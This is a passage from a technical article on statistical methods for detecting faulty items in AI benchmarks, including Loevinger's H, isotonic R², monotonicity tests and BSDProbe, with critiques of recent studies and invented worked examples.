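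For the larger test, reviewers read fifty flagged items from each of the nine benchmarks. On the benchmark with the best result, they confirmed 42, or 84%. *Squashing Fantastic Bugs*, Stanford HAI's news article about the work, gives 84% as the precision across all nine benchmarks, but Truong and colleagues claim only "up to 84%".

This result is not direct evidence for scalability coefficients, because the researchers chose the fifty items by tetrachoric correlation. They preferred that method because it had worked well on GSM8K and with varied language models, and because they considered that it needed little computation. Besides the familiar objections to item scalability (arbitrary cut-offs and dependence on the spread of difficulties), they note that the coefficient is not very sensitive to items with a negative slope, which is a drawback when looking for wrong answer keys.

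A precision of 84% is also hard to interpret without knowing how many of fifty randomly picked items would be faulty. The only such figure by the same broad criteria comes from the first 100 items of GSM8K, about 30 of which proved invalid. Fifty items picked at random might therefore contain about 15 faulty ones. About 93% of the faults among the first 100 items were in the automatic grading, which GSM8K-Platinum does not cover. Only about two items were ambiguous or wrongly keyed, compared with the nine or so expected from the GSM8K-Platinum labels. Perhaps the two groups of reviewers used different standards.

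Some of the confirmed faults show how an item can lose its connection to ability:

- The GSM8K grader compares the last number in an answer with the key. On one item it accepted $7 and rejected $7.00, although the question itself gives prices with two decimals.
- An AIR-Bench item asks in slang for a story about a scheming "bird", meaning a woman, to see whether language models will write a negative stereotype. Language models that misunderstand the word and write about actual birds do better.
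- In a ThaiExam item, the correct option was probably "seven nouns" before text recognition turned the Thai numeral seven into a three.

The AIR-Bench item is a plausible case of a falling item response function, because better comprehension can lower the score. The grading fault can be harder to detect. If the same language models write decimals on dozens of money problems, they fail those problems together. The items then correlate positively for a reason unrelated to arithmetic, which violates local independence but raises H.

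The flagged lists still helped the reviewer find 16 invalid GSM8K items that the earlier revision had missed. A language model can also save reviewers' time. When Truong and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 the first 100 GSM8K items, with the answer keys and some sample answers, it identified invalid items with 98% precision.

On GSM8K, precision also rose as the researchers added more language models to the pool, included more developers, and used larger and newer models. They recommend 60 to 80 language models from at least ten organizations, but their own pools for ThaiExam and AIR-Bench had only 40 and 41 models.

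### The signed isotonic R²

The second study, Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026), in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, proposes a new coefficient inspired by Loevinger's H. It relies on isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve or step function that is never allowed to fall. The calculation has four steps:

1. For an ordered pair of items i and j, fit a function that predicts the score on j from the score on i and never falls.
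2. Compute R², the share of the variance of j that this function explains. It equals one minus the squared errors around the function divided by the squared errors around the mean of j.
3. Give R² the sign of Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, to record the direction of the association.
4. Average the result for item i over all other items. Items with the lowest averages go to reviewers first.

Hardy and colleagues prove that no other nondecreasing function of item i explains more of the variance of item j. This could be useful for items with partial credit or continuous scores, but for items scored 0 or 1 the coefficient reduces to a much more familiar statistic.

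In the invented benchmark, item A has only two possible scores, so the function consists of two numbers, the predicted pass rates on item B for language models that fail A and for those that pass it. These rates are 10% and 47.5%. The second is higher, so isotonic regression leaves both unchanged. The squared errors sum to 21.75, compared with 24 around the overall mean, so R² is 1 − 21.75/24 = 0.094. This equals the square of the ordinary correlation, 0.306, as it does for any two 0/1 items with a positive association.

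If the association is negative, a function that may not fall cannot match the two rates. Its best fit is the overall pass rate for everyone, so R² is zero, with or without a minus sign. By the definition in the main text, the coefficient for two 0/1 items is therefore the squared correlation if the correlation is positive, and zero otherwise.

The appendix gives a different definition, which allows a falling function when it fits better. Under that definition, the coefficient for two 0/1 items with a negative association is minus the squared correlation. It is unclear which definition Hardy and colleagues used for their results.

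They attribute part of the coefficient's success to its ability to detect nonlinear patterns. For example, an ambiguous item might behave normally among weak respondents and become noisy among strong ones. But a straight line can pass through any two points, so when two 0/1 items are positively associated, linear regression fits them as well as any increasing curve. The HELM answers are all scored 0 or 1, so nonlinearity between pairs of items cannot explain any advantage the coefficient has over the ordinary correlation on these data.

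The main difference is the squaring. Suppose one item correlates at 0.3 with every other item, while another correlates at 0.6 with half of them and at 0 with the rest. Both have an average correlation of 0.3, but their average squared correlations are 0.09 and 0.18. The new coefficient favours items that correlate strongly with a few others, which may suit a benchmark with several topics.

Hardy and colleagues also say that the sign helps to expose inverted items, such as those with a wrong key, but this depends on whether the definition in the main text or the one in the appendix is used. An item that correlates at −0.3 with every other item scores 0 under the main-text definition and −0.09 under the appendix definition. With 50 language models, an item unrelated to all the others would score about 0.01 under the main-text definition, which counts only its accidental positive correlations,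 and about 0 under the appendix definition. The inverted item ranks last under both, but only the appendix definition clearly separates it from a pure-noise item. H and Z also separate the two, because both become negative for the inverted item.

### How well do the statistics rank faulty items?

Hardy and colleagues measured performance by the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty item looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect detection would give 1.

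They used HELM answers to three benchmarks, with fault labels from Truong and colleagues and from Vendrow and colleagues. They also used two tests taken by people. The first has 31 items, one of them faulty, and 7,780 respondents. The second is a pilot science test with 20 items and 106 responses to each.

| Statistic for ranking items | High-school mathematics | GSM8K | MMLU, five subjects | Human tests |
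|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed isotonic R², average over pairs | 0.908 | 0.873 | 0.861 | 0.983 |
| Ordinary correlation, average over pairs | 0.889 | 0.872 | 0.865 | 0.917 |
| Tetrachoric correlation, average over pairs | 0.765 | 0.872 | 0.866 | 0.896 |
| Mokken's Z | 0.788 | 0.871 | 0.871 | 0.933 |
| Correlation with the rest score | 0.789 | 0.870 | 0.871 | 0.896 |
| Signed isotonic R² with the rest score | 0.904 | 0.873 | 0.830 | 0.932 |
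| Slope in the two-parameter model | 0.711 | 0.873 | 0.837 | 0.917 |
| Difficulty in the two-parameter model | 0.670 | 0.746 | 0.761 | 0.771 |

On GSM8K, all the statistics except difficulty are within 0.003 of one another. On the five MMLU subjects, Z does slightly better than the new coefficient. The new coefficient is far ahead of Z only on high-school mathematics, where the plain average of the ordinary correlations comes within 0.02 of it. The table has no standard errors. If 30 of the 271 mathematics items were faulty, an AUC near 0.9 would have a standard error of about 0.04, although a comparison of two statistics on the same items would be more precise.

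Z and the correlation with the rest score agree to within 0.001 on all three benchmarks, as the formula for Z predicts. They differ more on the human tests, which are much shorter.

The rest score takes many values, so isotonic regression on it can pick up patterns that a straight line would miss. This version of the coefficient is much better than the ordinary correlation with the rest score on high-school mathematics (0.904 against 0.789) but worse on the five MMLU subjects (0.830 against 0.871). These results don't show a clear general advantage.

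Ranking items by difficulty alone finds faulty ones better than guessing on every data set, probably because a wrong answer key makes an item look hard by marking language models wrong when they answer correctly. A ranking based on ordinary correlations also partly reflects difficulty, because the maximum possible correlation between two items is lower when their difficulties differ. H corrects for this lower maximum, which may make it worse at detecting faulty items.

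Human tests usually have many more respondents than items, while AI benchmarks have the opposite. To see which statistics cope with few respondents, Hardy and colleagues drew 20 random subsamples from each AI benchmark, each with 50 language models and 200 items. They then ranked about 130 statistics by AUC. The average ranks, where lower is better, include:

| Statistic | Average rank |
|---|---|
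| Signed isotonic R² | 12.7 |
| Slope in the two-parameter model | 19.3 |
| Mokken's Z | 34.0 |
| Loevinger's H for the item | 35.3 |
| Summed violations of monotonicity | 59.5 |

The new coefficient had the best average rank but was not the best on every benchmark. On high-school mathematics, it scored 0.85 and a statistic from factor analysis scored 0.96. On the five MMLU subjects, the new coefficient scored 0.91 and the factor-analysis statistic 0.73. The monotonicity violations may have ranked poorly because a sample of 50 language models leaves very few at each level of the rest score. In another experiment, with 5,600 resamples of GSM8K and MMLU, the new coefficient again came first among the pairwise statistics. But all these resamples use the same language models, so they cannot show how the ranking would change with a different set of models.

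### Problems with the fault labels

The labels may favour statistics that resemble the tetrachoric correlation. Truong and colleagues' reviewers read items that this correlation had flagged, so a faulty item with a normal tetrachoric correlation was unlikely to receive a label unless the earlier revision had caught it.

The bias cannot fully explain the results, however. If all the labelled items in the five MMLU subjects were among the fifty with the lowest tetrachoric correlations, each would rank ahead of the other 515 items, and the tetrachoric correlation would have an AUC of at least 515/564, or 0.91. Hardy and colleagues report 0.866. Either some labelled items were outside those fifty, or the two studies used somewhat different data or computed the statistic differently.

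Missing labels are another problem. If the first 100 items of GSM8K are typical, around 300 of the 997 are faulty, counting grading errors. GSM8K-Platinum and the 16 additional finds account for only 104. If the labels contain little beyond these, the comparison treats about 200 faulty items as good. The AUC values then measure how well a statistic detects known faults, and may understate or overstate how well it detects faults in general.

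### No overall H yet

Neither Truong and colleagues nor Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue report an overall H or apply automated item selection to a benchmark, so their studies do not show how well any benchmark scales as a whole. A high AUC for item coefficients does not show this either, because it depends only on how the items rank by coefficient. The faulty items could have the lowest coefficients whether the benchmark's overall H is 0.1 or 0.6.

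A related study, *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), applied factor analysis to the results of more than 4,000 language models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which combines six benchmarks. A single general factor fitted better than six unrelated ones, with average errors of 0.06 and 0.09 respectively on a standard index of misfit. Combining the general factor with a specific factor for each benchmark reduced the error to 0.05. The study also found signs of local dependence between items under every structure it assumed. These results are evidence for a strong common factor, but also against treating all the items as locally independent measures of one trait.

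Anyone can calculate the missing coefficients from *Fantastic Bugs*, a public data set from Stanford AIMS Lab with the scored answers of 180 language models to 21,905 items from about a dozen HELM benchmarks. Not every model answered every item, so the coefficients have to be calculated separately for each benchmark. The highest-scoring models date from 2024, including two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the coefficients would describe an older and probably weaker pool of models than today's.

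## Does success on each item rise with overall performance?

An item can have a high scalability coefficient even though its pass rate rises among weak language models and falls among strong ones. To find such an item, an analyst has to compare pass rates at different levels of ability, using the rest score in place of the latent trait.

### Why the rest score can replace the trait

An item has manifest monotonicity if the proportion of language models that pass it never falls as the rest score rises. This is the observable counterpart of monotonicity in the trait. Koopman and colleagues prove that monotone homogeneity implies it for every item scored right or wrong. Their proof follows one by Junker (1993), in *Conditional Association, Essential Independence and Monotone Unidimensional Item Response Models*, and has three steps:

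1. Once θ is fixed, local independence makes the answers to the other items irrelevant to item j. The pass rate among language models with rest score r is therefore the average of P_j(θ) over those models, or P(X_j = 1 | R = r) = E[P_j(θ) | R = r].
2. Language models with higher rest scores tend to be higher on the trait. More exactly, for any trait level t, the share of models above t never falls as the rest score rises.
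3. P_j(θ) never falls as θ rises, so a group that is higher on the trait cannot have a lower average.

For example, suppose half the models in a pool are weak and half are strong, and that besides item j there are two other items, each of which weak models pass with probability 1/4 and strong models with probability 3/4. Strong models then make up 10% of the models with a rest score of 0, 50% of those with 1 and 90% of those with 2. If weak models pass item j 30% of the time and strong models 80%, its pass rates at the three rest scores are 35%, 55% and 75%. If a wrong answer key swaps the 30% and 80%, the pass rates are 75%, 55% and 35%.

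A fall too large to be due to chance contradicts monotone homogeneity, but it does not show which of the three assumptions has failed. In the benchmark described earlier, five algebra and five programming items measure two abilities correlated at 0.6, and every item becomes easier as the relevant ability rises. Yet the pass rates on an algebra item are 46%, 62%, 38% and 54% at rest scores of 3, 4, 5 and 6. The rest score covers the other four algebra items and all five programming items, so most language models with a score of 4 are good only at algebra, and most with a score of 5 are good only at programming. The pass rate drops between these scores because the rest score treats two abilities as one, even though the item is sound.

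When items allow partial credit, the second step of the proof can fail. Koopman and colleagues say that a fall in an item's scores as overall performance rises is then only heuristic evidence against the measurement model, unless the analyst first reduces the scores to two categories.

### Why the total score will not do

The first step of the proof does not hold for the total score, which every leaderboard already reports, because the total includes the item under test. Even with θ fixed, a language model that passes item j has a higher total than if it had failed.

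Grouping models by total score can hide a rising pass rate, because the total includes the item being tested. In an extreme case, all weak language models fail four items and all strong ones pass them, while 40% of the weak models and 60% of the strong ones pass a fifth item. The pass rate on the fifth item rises with ability, and it also rises with the rest score (the number of other items passed), from 40% at 0 to 60% at 4. The possible totals are 0, 1, 4 and 5. A weak model can reach a total of 1 only by passing the fifth item, and a strong model can end up with 4 only by failing it, so the pass rates at the four totals are 0%, 100%, 0% and 100%.

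Lengthening a benchmark does not always remove this problem, even though a single item then hardly affects the total. Junker and Sijtsma show in *Latent and manifest monotonicity in item response models* that, for some familiar measurement models with rising curves, the pass rate can fall as the total rises, and the falls become worse as the test gets longer. No such fall can occur in the population when the rest score is used instead of the total.

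### The standard procedure

The usual check in Mokken scale analysis works on one item at a time:

1. Compute every language model's rest score for the item and group models with the same score.
2. Merge neighbouring groups until each is large enough to give a reasonably stable pass rate.
3. Compare every pair of groups. Record a violation if the group with the higher rest scores has the lower pass rate.
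4. Ignore violations smaller than 0.03, the default in the R package mokken according to its manual page (van der Ark, in *Check of Monotonicity*).
5. Test each remaining violation with a one-sided Z test of whether the pass rate in the higher group is really lower.

In the invented benchmark of 100 language models and three items, a model's rest score for item B is its number of correct answers on items A and C.

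| Rest score | Language models | Pass item B | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 32 | 14 | 44% |
| 2 | 54 | 26 | 48% |

Item B passes the check because its pass rate never falls from one group to the next. Items A and C also pass, though C barely does, with rates of 22%, 68.2% and 68.4%. These results are weak evidence of monotonicity. The last two rates for item B differ by about 4 percentage points, with a standard error of about 11, so the data are also compatible with a sizeable drop. For a sample of this size, the package requires at least 50 respondents per group by default, so it would merge all three groups into one, leaving nothing to compare.

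In a larger invented example, an analyst divides 200 language models into four groups of 50 by their rest scores on another benchmark. The pass rates on one item, from the lowest group to the highest, are 30%, 50%, 62% and 40%. Two of the six comparisons between groups are violations, because the top group is 22 points below the third group and 10 points below the second. Their Z values are 2.20 and 1.01, so only the larger violation is significant at the 5% level. If the analyst had merged the groups into two groups of 100, the rates would have been 40% and 51%, and the item would have passed.

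### The crit value

The software can combine these results into a single number called crit. Crișan, Tendeiro and Meijer (2022), in *The Crit coefficient in Mokken scale analysis*, set out the full formula:

crit = 50(0.30 − H_j) + √v + 100v/c + 100m + 10√s + 1000s/c + 5z + 10√k + 100k/c

Here c is the number of comparisons, v the number of violations, m the largest violation, s the sum of the violations, z the largest Z value, and k the number of significant violations. For the item in the last example, c = 6, v = 2, m = 0.22, s = 0.32, z = 2.20 and k = 1. If its H_j is 0.10, crit is about 163.

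By the usual rules, a value above 80 casts serious doubt on the item, one from 40 to 80 is unclear, and one below 40 is no strong evidence of a problem. Molenaar and Sijtsma derived these rules from a limited set of real data sets, and no theory explains the weights in the formula. The first term penalizes items for scalability below 0.30, not for violations of monotonicity.

Crișan and her co-authors tested crit on simulated answers to ten items, with 1,000 data sets per condition. Some items had reversed, single-peaked or quadratic curves. When one of the ten items violated monotonicity, crit reached 80 for that item in the following percentages of data sets.

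| Respondents | Reversed curve | Single-peaked curve | Quadratic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.2 | 5.2 | 1.2 |
| 500 | 99.8 | 99.2 | 12.1 |
| 1,000 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 10.7 |

With 100 respondents, crit missed even a completely reversed curve more than nine times out of ten, partly because each group had to contain at least 50 respondents, which left at most two groups. Most published model pools are about this size, so passing the check with the default settings is almost no evidence that success on a benchmark item rises with overall performance.

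More respondents do not help if too many items are faulty. When five of the ten items had reversed curves, crit also flagged 87.5% of the sound items in samples of 1,000. This is probably because a sound item's rest score then covers four sound items and five reversed ones. That score tends to fall as ability rises, so the sound item appears to violate monotonicity. Counting the significant violations worked about as well as crit in most conditions. Wind advises users to look at the detailed results for each item rather than at the summary number crit provides.

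### Testing the whole curve at once

Pairwise comparisons can also mislead because more groups mean more comparisons, and the largest drop among six comparisons can look meaningful by chance. Tijmstra, Hessen and colleagues (2013), in *Testing Manifest Monotonicity Using Order-Constrained Statistical Inference*, propose a single test for all the groups together. It compares how well the data fit with and without the restriction that the pass rate may not fall as overall performance rises.

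The restricted fit is an isotonic regression, which the analyst finds by pooling. Whenever a group has a lower pass rate than the group before it, the analyst gives both their joint pass rate, and repeats this until no drops remain. With rates of 30%, 50%, 62% and 40%, only the last two groups need pooling. Their joint rate is 51%, so the fitted rates are 30%, 50%, 51% and 51%.

The test statistic is twice the difference between the log-likelihoods of the two fits:

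D = 2 × Σ n_g [p_g ln(p_g / q_g) + (1 − p_g) ln((1 − p_g) / (1 − q_g))]

where n_g is the size of group g, p_g its observed pass rate and q_g its fitted rate. Groups that needed no pooling contribute nothing. In the example, D is 4.9.

Whether 4.9 is unusually large depends on the true pass rates, which are unknown. By the usual large-sample calculation, about 9% of samples would give 4.9 or more if all four groups had the same true rate, but only about 4% would if the first group were clearly weaker and the other three equal. The pairwise Z test gave a one-sided p-value of 0.014 for the same drop. That p-value exaggerates the evidence because the analyst picked the largest of several comparisons.

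Kernel smoothing, another alternative Wind mentions, does not use groups. At each rest score, the analyst computes a weighted average of all language models' answers, giving more weight to models with similar rest scores. This produces a smooth curve on which local dips are easy to see. The analyst must choose how quickly the weights decline with distance. A slow decline can hide real dips, while a fast one makes the curve follow chance answers from a few models.

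### Conditional association

Monotone homogeneity also constrains how items relate to each other. The broadest constraint discussed here is conditional association, which Holland and Rosenbaum introduced. It applies to any division of the items into two sets, Y and Z, and to any two summaries of the answers in Y that never fall when an answer changes from wrong to right. Among language models with the same value on any chosen summary of the answers in Z, the two summaries of Y must not have a negative covariance. Junker treats this as a necessary condition for a single trait with local independence and rising curves.

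The condition covers far more cases than anyone can check, so analysts choose a few. Koopman and colleagues list three choices suggested by Straat and others. Analysts can compute the covariance of two items across all the language models, among models with the same answer to a third item, or among models with the same number of correct answers on all the remaining items. The first choice gives the familiar rule that no two items may correlate negatively.

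In the example with items A, B and C, all three covariances are positive in the whole pool, but one conditional covariance is negative. Of the 40 language models that pass item B, 26 also pass both A and C, 12 pass A but fail C, two pass C but fail A, and none fails both. The covariance of A and C in this group is −0.015. But only two models in the group fail A, and if A and C were unrelated there, both would pass C about 48% of the time. The negative value is therefore no evidence against monotone homogeneity.

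Conditional association can reveal a second trait even when the overall H is high, as it does on the benchmark of algebra and programming items. One such check compares an algebra item with a programming item among only the language models that have a rest score of four, meaning four correct answers on the other eight items. About 97% of these models are good at one subject and bad at the other, so those that pass the algebra item usually fail the programming item. In this group, the two items have a covariance of −0.15 and a correlation of −0.60. Only about 11% of the model pool has this rest score, so an analyst with 100 language models would have about 11 to work with.

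### BSDProbe

Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested monotonicity with BSDProbe, a method that uses only six language models at a time but runs each one on every question 20 times. They ordered the six models by benchmark accuracy and checked whether each item's pass rate rises along that order.

They did this with three sets of language models:

- Qwen3, six models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters
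- Qwen2.5, six models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters
- a mixed set of three Llama models, two GLM models and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1

The test uses the statistic D from above, with the six language models as groups and 20 answers per group. To see how large D can get by chance, Hu and colleagues chose 217 sets of six pass rates that never fall. Some were flat, some rose in a straight line and some rose in steps. For each set, they simulated 200,000 items and recorded how often D was at least as large as the observed value. They took the highest of the 217 proportions as the item's p-value and flagged the item if it was 0.05 or lower. Using the highest proportion is a sensible precaution because the p-value depends on the unknown true rates, as the earlier example showed.

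They applied the method to MMLU, GSM8K and four other benchmarks: GPQA (multiple-choice questions), MATH (mathematical problems), and PopQA and TriviaQA (short factual questions). The last three columns give the percentage of items flagged.

| Benchmark | Items | Qwen3 | Qwen2.5 | Mixed set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 31.8 | 26.8 | 31.0 |
| GPQA | 448 | 56.3 | 48.2 | 57.6 |
| GSM8K | 1,317 | 8.9 | 3.8 | 28.1 |
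| MATH | 5,000 | 8.2 | 4.3 | 7.3 |
| PopQA | 14,267 | 20.0 | 20.3 | 27.5 |
| TriviaQA | 7,993 | 25.3 | 25.8 | 37.0 |

The percentages for MATH are near 5%, the test's intended maximum false-positive rate. Some of those flags may still be real, because the test rarely flags items that all the language models pass or all fail. On GPQA, the test flags about half of the items with every set of language models, far too many to attribute to random variation in the 20 answers.

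Hu and colleagues also use the isotonic fit to record where along the six language models each item's fitted pass rate completes half its rise, and how many models the middle half of the rise spans. On average, this span is widest on GPQA with all three sets. On PopQA, 62% of the items have a flat fit for the Qwen3 models. Accuracy on PopQA ranges only from 13% to 28%, so most of these are probably items that all six models fail. Such items satisfy monotonicity but do not help rank the models.

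### Are the flagged items faulty?

Hu and colleagues describe one flagged item from each benchmark. The table shows how many of the 20 answers from each Qwen3 model the grader marked correct, with the models ordered from least to most accurate.

| Benchmark | Correct answers out of 20 | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 20, 0, 20, 19, 0, 1 | Two options are names for the same fallacy, but only one counts as correct |
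| GPQA | 19, 4, 3, 4, 0, 2 | The correct value, 200 mL, appears twice among the options |
| GSM8K | 6, 19, 3, 0, 0, 0 | The key is wrong |
| MATH | 17, 20, 20, 20, 0, 20 | The researchers' own software extracted the wrong number from a correct solution |
| PopQA | 0, 0, 0, 17, 0, 18 | "My Family" is the title of both a British sitcom and a 1995 film |
| TriviaQA | 19, 20, 10, 0, 0, 0 | The key names Ghana as the largest cocoa producer instead of Côte d'Ivoire |

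In the GSM8K item, a man staples 30 reports every 15 minutes from 8 a.m. until 11 p.m., which comes to 1,800 reports in 15 hours. The answer key lists 360 because its solution stops at 11 a.m. The three most accurate language models answered 1,800 every time and got no credit, while the second-weakest gave 360 as its answer 19 times. Since the pass rate falls after the second-weakest model and ends below the weakest model's rate, the isotonic fit pools all six models at 23%, and D is 81.1.

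The pass rate falls similarly on the TriviaQA item and, apart from small increases, on the GPQA item. These pass rates fall as overall performance rises, as one would expect when better language models are more likely to give an answer that differs from a wrong answer key. On the other three items, the pass rate jumps up and down. All 120 answers that the six Qwen3 models gave to the MMLU item were one of the two equivalent options, so the apparent differences in success only reflect which name each model chose more often.

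The six items show that the test can find real faults, including one in the researchers' own processing. However, they were chosen as illustrations, and Hu and colleagues do not report how many flagged items are faulty or compare the flagged items with a random selection. Most flagged GPQA items could still be sound. Hu and colleagues note that a flag can also result from a language model's specialization or from the scoring rules.

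### Does a reversal among six language models violate monotonicity?

Asking a language model the same question 20 times gives a precise estimate of that model's pass rate but does not increase the number of models. This matters because an item response function can mean either each model's chance of passing or the share of models at a given trait level that pass.

Under the individual reading, two language models with equal ability must have exactly the same chance of success on every item. A significant reversal then contradicts monotone homogeneity, provided the six models are in the right order. But requiring equal chances is very strict, because one model's training data may include a fact that is missing from an equally capable model's data.

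Under the share reading, such differences are expected, and reversals prove little. Suppose the shares of language models that pass an item at six increasing trait levels are 20%, 30%, 40%, 60%, 70% and 80%, and each model always gives the same answer. If one model is drawn independently from each level, the six will follow the expected order (failures first, then passes) on only 34% of such items. On the other 66%, at least one model passes the item all 20 times while a stronger one fails it all 20 times. D is then at least 55, more than enough to flag the item, so about two thirds of these items would be flagged even though their curves all rise.

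Real language models vary their answers more than this, but many of the counts in the examples above are close to 0 or 20. The calculation may also explain why GPQA has so many flags. Its questions have four options, and several of the weaker models score close to the 25% expected from guessing. Suppose two models have no relevant knowledge, and on each item each model always picks the same option, independently of the other. The weaker model will then be right and the stronger one wrong on about 19% of the items. With 20 answers from each model, the test will flag these items as clear reversals.

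The standard rest-score procedure largely avoids this problem by averaging over many language models in each group, but it needs a much larger pool of models that are not too similar to one another.

### Uncertainty about the order

Hu and colleagues also treat the order of the language models as known, although they estimated it from the same items. This circularity is minor, because even on GPQA a single item contributes only 1/448 of the accuracy. Small differences in accuracy are a bigger problem. On MATH, Qwen3-14B ranks above Qwen3-32B with 88.12% against 88.10%, a difference of one answer in 5,000. On GSM8K, the two have the same accuracy, and Hu and colleagues kept the order in which they had listed the models. If two models are equally able, an item on which the lower-ranked one does better is not evidence against monotonicity.

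This may partly explain why the share of flagged GSM8K items rises to 28.1% with the mixed set, where four of the six language models have accuracies between 92.0% and 94.5%. But the top four Qwen3 models are also close together, between 93.6% and 96.0%, and they produce far fewer flags. Models from the same family may be more likely to fail the same items than models from different developers.

The appendix is also unclear about how Hu and colleagues ordered the mixed set. The text describes a separate order for each benchmark, while a table heading describes one order for each type of task. If GSM8K shared an order with MATH, GLM-4-32B would probably be ranked strongest because it is the best on MATH, even though two other models are more accurate on GSM8K. A misplaced model would create reversals, but this one passes about 93% of the items, so it probably could not account for the whole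 increase.

An exact version of the test would keep the false-positive rate for each item at or below 5% by considering every possible set of nondecreasing pass rates. Hu and colleagues calibrate with 217 sets, which they state cannot guarantee this. Even the exact guarantee would apply only to an order fixed before anyone looked at the data.

### How far the flags depend on the language models chosen

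Hu and colleagues checked how stable the flags are by repeating the test on Qwen3 with fewer answers and with fewer language models. With 15 answers per item instead of 20, between 89.8% and 98.3% of the items on each benchmark kept the same decision. With three language models instead of six, always including the weakest and the strongest, that share ranged from 65.6% to 94.8%.

High agreement is easy to achieve when few items are flagged. On MATH, the six models flag 8.2% of the items, so a test that never flagged anything would agree with them on 91.8%. The last column of the table gives this baseline for each benchmark.

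| Benchmark | Agreement of three models with six (%) | Agreement if nothing were flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 79.2–84.2 | 68.2 |
| GPQA | 65.6–75.7 | 43.8 |
| GSM8K | 93.9–94.8 | 91.1 |
| MATH | 93.4–93.8 | 91.8 |
| PopQA | 88.4–90.3 | 80.0 |
| TriviaQA | 81.7–83.2 | 74.7 |

The high agreement on the two mathematical benchmarks is only two to four points above what flagging no items would achieve. On GPQA, removing one of the four middle models changes the decision on 7 to 17% of the items. Collecting more answers from the same models cannot remove this dependence on which models are included.

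Hu and colleagues also used their results to shorten the benchmarks. They excluded flagged items and preferred those with a steep, well-supported rise in success as overall performance increased. When they used the Qwen3 models both to choose 100 items and to evaluate the selection, the short versions reproduced the full ranking exactly on five benchmarks and almost exactly on GSM8K. The gaps between neighbouring models, relative to the full benchmark, were on average 17.9% larger than with the best competing method for each benchmark.

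A fairer test is to choose the items with one set of language models and use them to rank another. When Hu and colleagues chose items with the mixed set and ranked the Qwen3 models, the rank correlation with the full benchmark was at least 0.97 on MMLU, GPQA, PopQA and TriviaQA. It was 0.95 on GSM8K but only 0.72 on MATH, the benchmark with the fewest flagged items for the mixed set. All 18 language models in the study have at most 32 billion parameters, and the Qwen3 models ran with reasoning mode off, so it is unclear whether the same items would be flagged with today's strongest models.

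## Are the same items hardest for every language model?

As the earlier two-parameter example showed, the order of items by difficulty can change with ability even if all their curves rise. Take a flat logistic item with slope 0.5 and difficulty 0, and a steep one with slope 2 and difficulty 0.5. A language model at trait level θ = −1 passes the flat item with probability 0.38 and the steep one with probability 0.05. At θ = 2, the probabilities are 0.73 and 0.95. The flat item's log-odds minus the steep item's are 1 − 1.5θ, so the curves cross at θ = 2/3. If abilities in the model pool follow a standard normal distribution, about 50% of the models pass the flat item and 35% pass the steep one. The steep item is therefore harder overall, but easier for the strongest quarter of the pool.

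### Comparing two items within groups of language models

Tests of invariant item ordering look for such reversals, again with the rest score in place of the trait. A pair of items has a manifest invariant ordering if, at every rest score, the item that is harder overall has a pass rate no higher than the other's. Ligtvoet and colleagues built a test on this property in 2010. Koopman and Braeken (2024), in *Investigating the Ordering Structure of Clustered Items Using Nonparametric Item Response Theory*, describe how it works:

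1. Order the items by their overall pass rates.
2. For each pair, compute a rest score that leaves out both items.
3. Group language models by this rest score, merging small groups as in the monotonicity check.
4. Within each group, compare the two pass rates. Record a violation if the item that is harder overall has the higher rate.
5. Again ignore differences below 0.03, and test the others with a one-sided test.
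6. Remove the item with the most significant violations and start again, until no violations remain.

As in the monotonicity check, an item's pass rate in a rest-score group is an average of its item response function over the models in that group. Both items are averaged over the same models, so if one item's curve is never above the other's, its average cannot be higher either. This argument works even if the curves do not rise, but it requires local independence. That assumption fails if, for example, the rest score includes a near-copy of one of the two items, because models with high rest scores will then do unusually well on that item.

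Here is what the test might find for the flat and the steep item in an invented pool of 200 language models.

| Rest score | Language models | Pass the flat item | Pass the steep item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest group | 50 | 16 | 1 |
| Second group | 50 | 22 | 6 |
| Third group | 50 | 28 | 25 |
| Highest group | 50 | 37 | 48 |
| All | 200 | 103 | 80 |

Both items satisfy the monotonicity check, because each column rises from group to group. The order of difficulty reverses in the highest group, where 35 models pass both items, 13 pass only the steep one and 2 pass only the flat one. If the steep item were at least as hard as the flat one for these models, the probability of a split at least this favorable to the steep item would be at most 0.004.

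The test can miss the reversal when groups are larger. With two groups of 100, 65 models in the upper group pass the flat item and 73 pass the steep one. If 24 of these models pass only the steep item and 16 pass only the flat one, the probability of such a split is about 0.13, and the test does not flag the pair.

For items scored right or wrong, the rest-score method of older Mokken analyses makes the same comparison. Mokken's P-matrices use a simpler grouping. One matrix gives the proportion of respondents who pass both items of each pair, and the other gives the proportion who fail both. For the earlier benchmark with items A, C and B, from easiest to hardest, the numbers of language models out of 100 are:

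| Pass both / fail both | A | C | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 54 / 14 | 38 / 18 |
| C | 54 / 14 | – | 28 / 28 |
| B | 38 / 18 | 28 / 28 | – |

If the item ordering is invariant, the first number in each cell should never rise from left to right along a row, and the second should never fall. The matrix meets both conditions. Each row compares two items among the models that pass a third item and among those that fail it. In the last row, 38 of the 40 models that pass B also pass A, and 28 also pass C.

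An analyst could detect the reversal between the flat and the steep item only with a very hard third item that few models outside the top quarter pass. A rest score based on many items usually separates strong models from weak ones more reliably than a single item does.

Both methods require comparing many pairs of items. A benchmark of 500 items has 124,750 pairs, and MMLU, with 14,042 items, has almost 99 million. Items with nearly equal pass rates are a particular problem because chance may determine which one counts as harder in the first step.

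### H^T, the transposed coefficient

The transposed coefficient, H^T, describes how consistently the language models order the items. It is the scalability coefficient H with rows and columns exchanged, so an error occurs when the model with the lower total score passes an item that the model with the higher total score fails.

Suppose two language models solve 80 and 40 of 100 items, and the weaker one solves 2 items that the stronger one fails. These numbers match those of items A and B earlier. Chance alone would again produce 8 errors on average, so the coefficient for this pair is also 1 − 2/8 = 0.75.

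For the whole pool, one adds up the covariances of all pairs of language models and divides by the sum of the largest covariances that their totals allow:

H^T = Σ Cov(n, o) / Σ Cov_max(n, o)

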